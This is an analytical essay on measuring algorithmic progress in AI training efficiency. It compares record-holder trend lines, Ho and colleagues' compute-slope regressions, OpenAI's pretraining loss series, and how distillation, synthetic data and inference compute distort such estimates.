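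In the leave-one-out results, removing a single model can also raise the rate enormously, which neither of them discussed. Scher was mainly looking for models that made the rate too high, and found that removing one seldom lowered it much. But at a score of 40, removing one can raise the slope from 1.2 to 4.2 orders of magnitude a year, or from 16× to about 17,000×. At 35, it can raise the rate from 26× to about 9,500×. Both lines start on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Without R1, Grok 3 would probably become the first model at both scores. So the 16× in the table seems to depend on whether one efficient model has a published compute figure.

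Shah also objected more generally that the results varied widely and seemed to depend on choices that should hardly matter. Scher replied that the variation was a reason to distrust any particular number, but not the conclusion that catch-up is faster than 3× a year, because even the lower results were mostly above 3×. Shah agreed that 3× was too low, but still expected the method to overestimate catch-up progress, because later models are more likely to have training aimed at the benchmarks and to use extra compute when answering.

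### The same method with other data

Ho and colleagues (2025) had used nearly the same method in an appendix, with their own capability scale in place of the Artificial Analysis index. They divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band they started with the first model that had a compute estimate, kept each later model that used less compute than all the earlier ones, and fitted a line if at least three models qualified. The ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They called the method "quite unreliable" and relied on their main estimate of 6×.

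The estimate can depend heavily on where the band is placed. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 gives 400× and the band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300×, but the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10×. The bands are also wide. At the compute slope Ho's team estimated from the Llama models, rising 0.3 units, the width of a band, takes about six times as much compute. A low-compute model at the bottom of a band can therefore seem to match a high-compute one at the top, although much of the compute saving comes from its lower ability. Narrower bands would reduce this problem but leave too few models to fit a line.

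Scher objects that the main estimate is no better supported, because its compute slope comes from only 12 models in three Llama families. The objection is fair about the amount of data, but the models within each family share a training method, which removes the differences in efficiency that distort the lines. Adding more models would not help if most of the variation among them came from those differences.

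Ho's team also did the reverse, tracking the best capability score at a fixed compute budget. Across 19 budgets, the score rose by a median of 0.4 units a year. At their average compute slope, that is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 11× a year, close to the 10× from the bands. But the conversion reintroduces the uncertain slope, and the slopes of the three Llama families would give anything from 7× to 28×.

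Scher also tracked the lowest price per token for a given score, which fell by 82× a year on his weighted mean and 37× on the median. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of an answer, because reasoning models produce many more tokens. He cites a 2025 analysis by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for the number of tokens and finds that the cost fell by 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× for open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Scher takes the price trends as slight evidence against a rate of 20× to 60× for training.

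### What happened by September 2026

Scher used his overall estimate of 20× a year to make a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Epoch AI, and he listed its score as 65.9. He predicted that a year later, the model that reached a score of 65 with the least compute would have used about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and he offered to bet on it. Shah declined because the stakes would have had to reach six or seven figures to be worth his time, but he gave his own forecast.

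| | Central forecast (FLOP) | Fall in a year | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 13× | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |

The two had argued at length and then made nearly the same prediction. Shah added that the target would tend to overstate what he considered catch-up progress, so he expected the true rate to be slower than his forecast implied.

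Shah's forecast assumed that the index would change predictably, but it did not. Artificial Analysis revised the index seven times between January and September 2026, after which only three of the ten original tests remained, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The January revision alone lowered the highest score from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. Scores have continued to change since then. Qwen 3.8 27B had a score of 52 in August, according to Willison (2026) in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists it at 20.

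Taken literally, both forecasts probably failed. On 6 August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Any model that reached 65 in the following weeks was presumably one of the most capable available and almost certainly used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. But any such failure is due to the harder tests and has no bearing on algorithmic progress.

A more sensible test is whether a model trained with less compute has matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* gives the DeepSeek model a score of 32.9 after the January revision. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released on 24 February 2026, scored 37.1, apparently on the same version, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)*. It uses 3 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per training token. Its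 total training compute would be within Shah's interval if it was trained on up to about 55 trillion tokens. It would match Shah's central forecast only at 17 trillion tokens, and Scher's only at 11 trillion.

If the model took about as much compute as its similar-sized predecessor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Alibaba would then have beaten the DeepSeek model in five months with a fifth of its compute, and a model trained with even less compute may have done so by September. The compute needed would have fallen at least fivefold over the year, which is faster than 3× and inside both intervals but does not decide between the central forecasts.

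Scher's starting score of 65.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp may be wrong. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* lists the model's results on all ten tests of the old index, and their plain average is 57. Scher may have used the score of the later DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out that December. The mistake would hardly affect his trend lines, because the thresholds above 45 have no weight in the mean and the median barely changes. It would matter more for the forecasts, because a score of 65 would then be a higher standard than matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

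The old score of 65 converts to roughly 41 on the revised index, based on the DeepSeek model's drop from 57 to 32.9 and the drop in the highest score from 73 to 50. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B falls short of that. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B reached about 42 in its reasoning mode, judging by figures from Artificial Analysis (2026). But if all 27 billion of its parameters are active and it was trained on more than about 23 trillion tokens, it used more compute than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The known scores and sizes are therefore not enough to tell whether the compute needed to meet this stricter standard fell at all during the year.

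## Holding the developer or the training method fixed

The record-holder lines need no compute slope, but they compare models from different developers, so a difference in the developers' skill can look like progress. Ho and colleagues put more trust in the method behind their main estimate of 6× a year. That method needs a compute slope, but takes it only from families of models that one developer trained in the same way. Whitfill's hidden efficiency term should be the same throughout such a family, so it can't bias the slope.

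### Slope first, efficiency second

The equation is

*C* = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability on the team's common scale for many benchmarks, *k* is the compute slope, and *b* is the model's efficiency. The logarithm is natural, so *k* is the gain in capability when compute grows by a factor of e.

The first step is to estimate *k*. Ho's team had enough data for three families, all from Meta: the original Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. They fitted a line to each family and averaged the three slopes to get *k* = 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability.

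The second step uses this slope to calculate *b* = *C* − *k* × ln(compute) for every model with a compute estimate, whoever trained it. A model with a high *b* does well for its compute. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The annual factor follows from the ratio of the two numbers, like *g*/*k* in the four-model example:

exp(Δ*b*/*k*) = exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

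Put differently, methods take about 16 months to gain the 0.39 units that make up for a tenfold cut in compute.

An ordinary regression estimates the slope *k* and the time trend jointly, from models whose compute rises with their date. Here the models in each family are close in date but far apart in compute, so differences in date have almost no effect on the estimate of *k*.

### The same scores with a different slope

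The team repeated the second step with each family's own slope, and again with a slope from all models pooled. They also followed two groups of models: the most capable at each date, and the most efficient (those with the highest *b*), whatever their size. Brackets show 95% intervals, except for the 9×, where they show the range of estimates.

| Source of the slope | *k* | Most capable models | Most efficient models |
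|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6× | 9× (3 to 40) |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) |

A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways. Each unit of *b* corresponds to more compute, and *b* rises faster because growth in compute accounts for less of the growth in capability. *b* rises by 0.26 a year with the Llama 2 slope and by 0.40 with the Llama 3.1 slope.

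In fact the slope accounts for the whole column of estimates for the most capable models. Their capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. The central estimate assigns 0.297 of that to better methods and leaves 0.253 for compute, which at a slope of 0.168 means that compute grew about 4.5× a year. The annual factor is then

exp(0.55/*k*) ÷ 4.5

The first part is the growth in effective compute needed to explain the rise in capability, and dividing it by 4.5 removes the growth in actual compute. Inserting the five slopes gives 4.7×, 3.5×, 22×, 5.9× and 2.7×, which match the published figures apart from rounding. The five estimates have the same growth rates for capability and compute, and differ only in the slope, which is the gain in capability expected from a given increase in compute.

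The intervals for the three families are too narrow, because they cover the scatter of *b* around its trend and treat *k* as if it were known exactly. (The lower limit of 1× for Llama 2 is a rounded 1.3×, so even that interval doesn't quite include zero progress. The paper gives the overall range as 1× to 50×, which became 2× to 50× in Ho's later table.)

Following the most efficient models gives an estimate of 9×, compared with 6× for the most capable models. The higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that efficient developers improve faster, because the most efficient models are also record-holders, and *b* can rise just because more developers release models. This effect should be weaker for the most capable models, since a developer can also set a capability record by spending more. The 6× estimate is more relevant for forecasting the next leading model.

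### Why pooling raises the slope

The family slopes are based on only 12 models, but a regression can use every model that has a compute estimate. Ho's team fitted capability against compute across all of them, ignoring family and date, and got a slope of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24).

But later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through models from different years means attributing the gains from both to compute. In the four-model example, a line through Frontier A and Frontier B has a slope of 40 points per tenfold increase in compute, twice the true value. Both models lie on this line and therefore have the same *b*, so there seems to have been no progress. Ho's team identifies this bias and expects it to make the slope too high and the estimated rate of progress too low.

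The pooled interval doesn't include 0.168. If the family slope is right, the extra models have only made a wrong answer more precise.

The true value could still be lower than the pooled 2.7×. Differences between developers also affect the pooled slope, lowering it if developers with small budgets are more efficient. The published slope contains both errors, and the fit can't separate them.

### Where the 20× comes from

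Ho's 2026 table for Epoch AI lists 20× a year beside the 6×. The higher figure comes from an appendix to the same 2025 paper, where the team used ordinary least squares to regress capability on log compute and release date, the same kind of equation as in the four-model example. They estimated a gain of 0.37 units a year at fixed compute (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46), which they converted to about 20× a year.

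The appendix doesn't give the slope, but it must be about 0.12, because 0.37/0.12 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. The slope was 0.22 without the date term, so adding that term raises the estimate from about 3× a year to 20×. If both regressions used the same models, the standard omitted-variable formula implies that models with ten times the compute came out only about seven months later on average, so even a loose link between compute and date can change the estimate this much.

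The family slope lies between the two. If 0.168 is correct, the regression underestimates the slope by about a quarter. Whitfill's theorem implies that this would happen if developers with ten times the compute were typically 1.8 times less efficient than others at the same date. A gap of that size raised 3× to 6.9× in the earlier worked example, and here it would raise 6× to about 20×.

Ho's team blames the problem with the 20× estimate on the correlation between compute and algorithmic improvement, and is somewhat reassured that the regression broadly agrees with the other methods. Correlation alone would only make the estimate imprecise, whereas selection would make it too high. However, the Llama 3.1 family alone has a slope of 0.12, the same as the regression, and differences between developers can't explain that. So the regression may be right, and the argument against it depends on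 the two older families.

### Twelve models from one company

Each family's slope comes from a line fitted to four points, and the average depends heavily on Llama 3.1. Dropping that family raises the average slope to 0.19 and lowers the estimate to about 4× a year. Using only Llama 3.1 gives an estimate of 20× a year.

Ho's team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Distillation could have flattened the line by making the smaller models unusually good, but as far as the team knows, Meta did not distil them. If Shah is right that the largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, was inefficient for its compute, then efficiency varies within the family, and the slope is too low for the same reason that it can be in a mixed sample.

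The second step also applies Meta's slope to models from OpenAI, Google and other companies, which assumes that extra compute helped them exactly as much as it helped Meta. If these companies get more from a larger run than Meta did, *b* will include part of the gain from their increased compute and overstate algorithmic progress. The only check against another developer is weak. Including distilled models added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family to the average and moved the estimate only to about 5×.

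Models within a family may not scale the way developers normally do. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, whereas a developer with a growing budget would normally increase both parameters and data. The difference matters little, at least for loss. By Hoffmann's equation, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens cuts the reducible part of the loss by 32%, while spending ten times the compute, divided in the best proportion between parameters and data, would cut it by 30%.

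A better set of model families would help more in estimating the slope *k* than a larger sample of unrelated models. Five or six developers would each need to release models in at least four sizes, trained with one recipe, and publish the training compute for each. The models would also need to span the compute budgets of the frontier models to which the slope is applied, since *k* may change with scale.

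### When the lead changes hands

Holding the training method fixed prevents bias in the slope but not in the time trend. The rise in *b* still comes from whichever companies were ahead at each date, and the leading companies changed.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of comments begun in 2024), looked at each company separately on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the same kind of scale as the 2025 paper. The overall frontier began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's best models sped up similarly only in late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled and the company caught up. Each company sped up once, at a different time, but someone who looked only at whichever company was ahead could count two accelerations.

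Ho's team found a similar break in their own series. The best available capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. Assuming the central slope and compute growth of 4.5× a year throughout, those rates imply efficiency gains of 1.8× a year before the break and 13× after it. The 6× estimate would then average two very different periods. But the evidence for the break is not strong. The change fell just short of the twofold threshold the team had set, and their procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none. The efficiency calculation also applies a slope from Meta's models, none of which were reasoning models, to a period in which reasoning models took the lead.

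### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Following a single developer keeps changes in which developer leads from affecting the estimate. The simplest example is Ho's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025). They used about the same amount of training compute, so the whole difference in score is due to something else. GPT-3 scores about 44% and gpt-oss-20b about 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3's successors score close to the maximum.

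Converting those 41 points into a compute factor requires a slope relating score to compute. GPT-4 scored about 86% and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If compute had produced that entire improvement, gpt-oss-20b's gain would be equivalent to about a 60-fold increase in compute, or 2.2× a year over five years. But OpenAI's methods also improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so this slope is too steep for the same reason as the pooled one. If better methods produced half of the improvement, the slope is half as steep and the rate is 4.9× a year. Ho's range of 2× to 5× is about the same.

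GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b can also be compared directly, since their scores are nearly equal. OpenAI matched GPT-4's score about two and a half years later with almost 70 times less compute, a reduction of close to 6× a year. This comparison doesn't require estimating a slope, but it does depend on an estimate of GPT-4's compute made outside OpenAI.

All of these figures come from a single company, so none of them reflects a gap in skill between developers such as xAI and Anthropic. But the comparison still involves two different kinds of model. GPT-3 was among the largest training runs of its day, and gpt-oss-20b is a small model that OpenAI made to be cheap to run. In effect, the comparison measures catch-up progress within OpenAI, from its former frontier models to a later follower. It also leaves out any compute OpenAI used on stronger models that helped to train the small one. And because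 it uses only one pair of models, it can't show how much the estimate would change with another pair.

### OpenAI's loss on its own code

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is much fuller, with 13 models. The company measured all of them on the same held-out sample of code from its own codebase. Pachocki's post puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

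Cotra and Denain, who analysed the figures for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 and left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The sevenfold acceleration comes from these lines.

Such a series avoids several of the problems in the mixed samples. Other companies can't enter or leave it, so a growing share of efficient newcomers can't be mistaken for progress. The test stays the same. Nobody has to guess the compute of a closed model, but only because the series contains no compute figures, so it can't be used to separate the effect of compute from that of efficiency. The machine-learning author Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart and wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

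The next table shows how widely the estimated gain from better methods varies with the assumptions about OpenAI's compute and about how much ten times the effective compute lowers the loss on this code. Every estimate uses the recent fall of 0.156 a year. All the assumed values are invented, because OpenAI has published neither quantity.

| Assumed growth in compute a year | Gain from methods, if a tenfold increase lowers loss by 0.05 | The same, if it lowers loss by 0.08 |
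|---|---|---|
| 5× | 260× | 18× |
| 20× | 66× | 4.5× |
| 80× | 16× | 1.1× |

Compute may have grown quickly during these months. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) objects that METR's analysis should have included a mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem around March 2026. OpenAI would then have been able to apply two years of accumulated research all at once, and to use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing. If this explanation is right, the line after February combines a burst of compute with methods that OpenAI had discovered earlier, so its slope is a poor measure of how fast researchers were finding new ones.

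The earlier, flatter line is no easier to interpret. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the loss fell by about 0.08 within a few months, which is more than the fitted line falls in the whole period up to February 2026. After that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, it hardly changed up to GPT-5.2, which came out 33 months after GPT-4. By this measure, the flat loss could mean that OpenAI's pretraining methods did not improve, if it used the same compute for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, or that they improved by 3× a year, if it used a twentieth of the compute.

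GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. If OpenAI published the pretraining compute of both, their ratio would give the efficiency gain between them without any slope or regression. A few such pairs would be more useful than a longer loss curve.

Even with compute figures, the series would describe progress on one kind of text. If a company puts more code into its training data, its models will get better at predicting code, perhaps at the expense of other things, and Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the routine choices that pretraining teams adjust. Patel and Han compared their recipes on ten benchmarks instead of by loss on a fixed text because the models were trained on different datasets, as OpenAI's were. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI describes the held-out sample as small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of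 measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

The series also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The opposite mismatch has also appeared since February, with loss falling faster while broad capability indices have stayed on trend. To explain this, METR hypothesizes in a December 2026 research note that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). An efficiency gain calculated from loss therefore need not equal one calculated from capability, even for the same models from the same company.

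Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which Kaplan shows next to OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. The two curves can be used to test whether other developers sped up when OpenAI did, if each curve is compared only with its own past. But both charts plot loss against time, so the second curve has the same limitation as the first.

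## Training compute that goes uncounted

A compute figure can leave out much of the computation behind a model, so adding compute figures to these loss curves would help less than it seems. The database that supplied Scher's figures is meant to cover pretraining and post-training. It excludes other computation, such as generating synthetic data (training text written by another model), according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Scher says most of the figures he used cover only pretraining.

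These gaps make followers look more efficient than they are. A follower's developer can use a stronger model that someone else trained, or make up for a small training run with longer answers. In both cases, the compute column shows only part of the compute used.

### What a student gets from its teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a network learns only from the token that came next at each position. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" network assigned to every possible next token, so it also learns which other tokens were plausible. Many developers use a cruder version, training the student on text that the teacher generated.

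Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the full cost into three parts. With the usual approximations, their formula is

compute = 6*N*ₛ*D*ₛ + 2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ + 6*N*ₜ*D*ₜ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and the subscripts stand for student and teacher. The first term is the student's own training, the second is the cost of running the teacher over the student's data, and the third is the teacher's training. A compute database normally records only the first. Even the second can be large. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, running it takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the student.

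DistilBERT is the standard historical example of uncounted training compute. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) used Google's language model BERT, then a year old, as the teacher for a student model with 40% fewer parameters. The student kept 97% of BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tests (77.0 against 79.5). Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's. A researcher who took the 97% and 3% figures at face value would record a 33-fold efficiency gain in one year.

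The 3% and 97% figures both make DistilBERT look better than it is. The DistilBERT paper gives no compute figure for BERT. It reports that DistilBERT took eight GPUs about 90 hours to train, and that RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's design and a much longer training run, took 1,024 GPUs for a day. DistilBERT therefore used 2.9% as many GPU-hours as RoBERTa, so the 3% probably compares it with RoBERTa rather than BERT. Its share of the compute used to train BERT, its actual teacher, was almost certainly higher. The 97% overstates DistilBERT's performance because weaker models also do fairly well on GLUE. The older model ELMo scored 68.7, and DistilBERT kept only 77% of BERT's lead over it.

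The student also benefited from the teacher's compute in two ways. Sanh's team built the student from every second layer of BERT, so it started with trained parameters, and then trained it to match BERT's probabilities. Starting from random parameters instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, and dropping the loss term that matched the probabilities lowered it by 3.0. Either change would have more than doubled the student's gap to BERT.

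Distillation would have saved no compute if the team had first had to train BERT. Busbridge's team found the same more generally, in experiments with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. According to the scaling law they fitted, a developer who trains a teacher for only one student always gets a worse model than one who uses all the compute to train a model of the student's size directly. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives the better model until the student's training compute passes a threshold that rises with the student's size. These experiments measured loss on ordinary web text, so they don't show how much a student can gain from a reasoning model's written solutions.

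### None, a tenth or all of the teacher's compute

Suppose Follower A in the four-model example learned from Frontier A, whose score it matched two years later with a tenth of the compute. The annual rate of algorithmic progress then depends on how much of the teacher's 10²⁴ FLOP we count as part of the student's training compute. The last column repeats the calculation for a newer, more efficient teacher trained with 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

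| Share of the teacher's training charged to Follower A | Rate a year, Frontier A as teacher | Rate a year, newer teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| A tenth | 2.2× | 2.7× |
| All | 0.95× | 1.4× |

Counting a tenth of the teacher's training compute toward each student is fair if ten students use the same teacher. If Frontier A is the teacher, counting all of its compute can never show progress, because the student's total then includes all the compute used to train its predecessor. With the newer teacher, some progress remains because better methods went into the teacher. A regression on all four models gives the same rates if Follower B has its own teacher and is assigned teacher compute in the same proportion.

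Regulators face the same accounting problem, since some laws apply only to models above a compute threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting the training compute of any teacher that the developer trained, and queries to other companies' models, but exempting open models that others released. Under that rule, Follower A's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if its developer had also trained Frontier A, and 10²³ FLOP if the developer had downloaded Frontier A. The rule closes a loophole for regulators, but using it to measure progress would give two rates for the same network.

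Training compute is even harder to count when models are built from one another. Casper and colleagues complain that DeepSeek's reported cost for DeepSeek-V3, under $6 million, left out the cost of its teacher model, R1. But DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's base model, so adding all of R1's cost to V3's would count the same pretraining run twice.

DeepSeek also used R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for which rough compute figures are available. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Qwen models were each trained on 18 trillion tokens, as the 72-billion-parameter version was, the 32-billion-parameter student had already used 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding all of R1's compute slightly more than doubles that total, and it multiplies the 14-billion-parameter student's total by 3.6. Leaving out R1's compute therefore understates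 the total by a larger factor for smaller students, which makes small models look especially efficient. This is the negative covariance in Whitfill's theorem, so it raises the estimated rate.

### Whether to exclude distilled models

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the data for their main 2025 estimate to isolate the relation between capability and the compute used in the final training run. Scher calls this exclusion unprincipled for measuring catch-up progress. He argues that existing models will by default help train later ones, so an estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls should include that help. He makes an exception for models that their owners keep from competitors, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

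Scher's argument is convincing for catch-up progress, because a developer who can download a suitable teacher model pays nothing for its training. It doesn't apply to frontier progress.

In the 2025 study the choice made little difference. Including distilled models moved the estimate only from 6× to about 5× a year, and some of that may be due to the Qwen 2.5 family, which entered the slope at the same time. (The published inputs for the second estimate give 6.3×, not 5×, but one of them is rounded to a single decimal place, which is enough to explain the difference.)

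The paper reports results for each family's slope, which separates the two changes. With the Llama slope, the rate is 5× with or without distilled models, and with the Llama 3.1 slope it is 20× either way. With the Llama 2 slope, it falls from 4× to 3×. These rates follow the most capable models at each date, which are seldom distilled. But even among the most efficient models, where distillation should matter more, the rate with the Llama slope rises only from 8× to 9×, and the rates with the other two slopes do not change.

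The comparison is less reassuring because the smaller dataset may also contain distilled models. Ho and colleagues point out that laboratories often don't disclose distillation, and that OpenAI may have partly distilled even a frontier model, o3, from GPT-4.5. If both datasets contain many unrecognised distilled models, comparing them can't show how much distillation matters.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that training on other models' output is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough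 to distil R1. American companies also distil their own models. Meta, for instance, used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models.

None of this shows what share of models are distilled, and outsiders can't easily work it out from the models' behaviour. For each model distilled from R1, *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing a model's origins from its output, identified a small group of related models but had difficulty picking out the exact parent. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes the ancestry of current models as "deeply entangled", because possible teachers may have learned from one another.

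How much compute distillation saves is almost as uncertain. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce compute several-fold across a broad set of benchmarks, and by far more on a narrow set. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method used to train it.

If distillation made a student model's recorded compute a fifth of the true figure, and the share of students in a sample rose from zero to half over three years, a true rate of 3× a year would look like 3.9×, even with the right compute slope. That error is too small to turn 3× into Scher's median of 16×. Ho also notes in an essay for Epoch AI that some studies find very fast progress even though they try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. A line fitted to a few record-holders is more sensitive to the error, because a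 single student at the end of the line can determine its slope.

### Synthetic data and post-training

Generating synthetic data usually takes much less compute than training the model that generates it. In the extreme case of Microsoft's phi-4, generating the synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI. Adding a quarter to Follower A's compute would lower the rate in the example from 3.2× to 2.8× a year. The larger omission is the compute used to train GPT-4o, which generated phi-4's synthetic data. Developers also use models to filter data, build practice tasks and grade answers during reinforcement learning, and public totals rarely include that compute.

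Post-training has so far added a lot of ability for little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI spent less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute on turning it into the reasoning model o1. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. (OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o.)

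Leaving out a tenth or a fifth of a model's compute has little effect on the estimated annual rate of algorithmic progress. Scher believes post-training took less than 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models he studied, with Grok 4 among the exceptions. But when Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with 4× to 5× a year for pretraining. If post-training catches up with pretraining, a database that records only pretraining will miss half the total. In a comparison with a model two years older that had almost no post-training, this would raise the estimate from 3× a year to 4.2×.

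The 2024 regression avoids this error because it measures pretraining loss, which excludes both the compute used in post-training and the resulting gains. This also means it misses some of the fastest recent progress. Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

### Compute spent on answers

Reasoning models rely partly on compute used when they answer. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so longer answers take more compute. Suppose a reasoning model with 10 billion active parameters matches an older model's score with 10²⁴ FLOP less training, but writes 10,000 more tokens per answer. If the two models otherwise use the same compute per answer, the extra tokens add 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to each answer, which offsets the training compute saved after five billion answers.

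A popular chatbot could reach that number within weeks, but a criminal who needs help with one attack never would. Scher and Shah disagree over a similar distinction. Scher ignores the compute used to answer because dangerous tasks tend to cost little, and cites a study in which AI-developed software exploits cost about $24 per success. Shah replies that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the cost of a capability, though it used to be, and that the cost of answers matters for the economically useful tasks that models are only beginning to manage.

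Longer answers don't always take more computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about seven times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B on the Artificial Analysis index, but it uses only 3 billion parameters per token. By the same approximation, its answers took about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the older model's. These estimates ignore the computation needed to read the questions and the extra computation per token in long answers. The newer model cost more to run at Scher's prices because of what providers charged per token, so uncounted compute used for answering probably doesn't explain its apparent efficiency.

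The amount of compute models use to answer questions also affects their scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt instead of about 64,000. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets, over a wide range.

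### Prices in place of training compute

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, account for answering compute by replacing training compute with the price of running a benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, with price records from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

log(price) = constant + *a* × logit(score) + *b* × years

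Here *b* shows how fast the price changes at a fixed score. A price can also fall because sellers accept lower profits or because chips get cheaper. To reduce the effect of changing profits, the team looked separately at open-weight models, which any provider can host, so they should sell for close to the cost of running them. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, the team assumed hardware costs fall by 30% a year and multiplied the annual factor by 0.7.

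The main sample also leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The table calls the remaining models "best value" and gives the results for GPQA Diamond.

| Sample | Price records | Fall in price a year | After removing cheaper hardware (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value, all models | 53 | 5.3× | 3.7× (1.7 to 8.1) |
| Best value, open models | 35 | 4.6× | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
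| All models | 135 | 3.8× | 2.6× (1.5 to 4.8) |
| All open models | 72 | 1.2× | 0.85× (0.4 to 1.7) |

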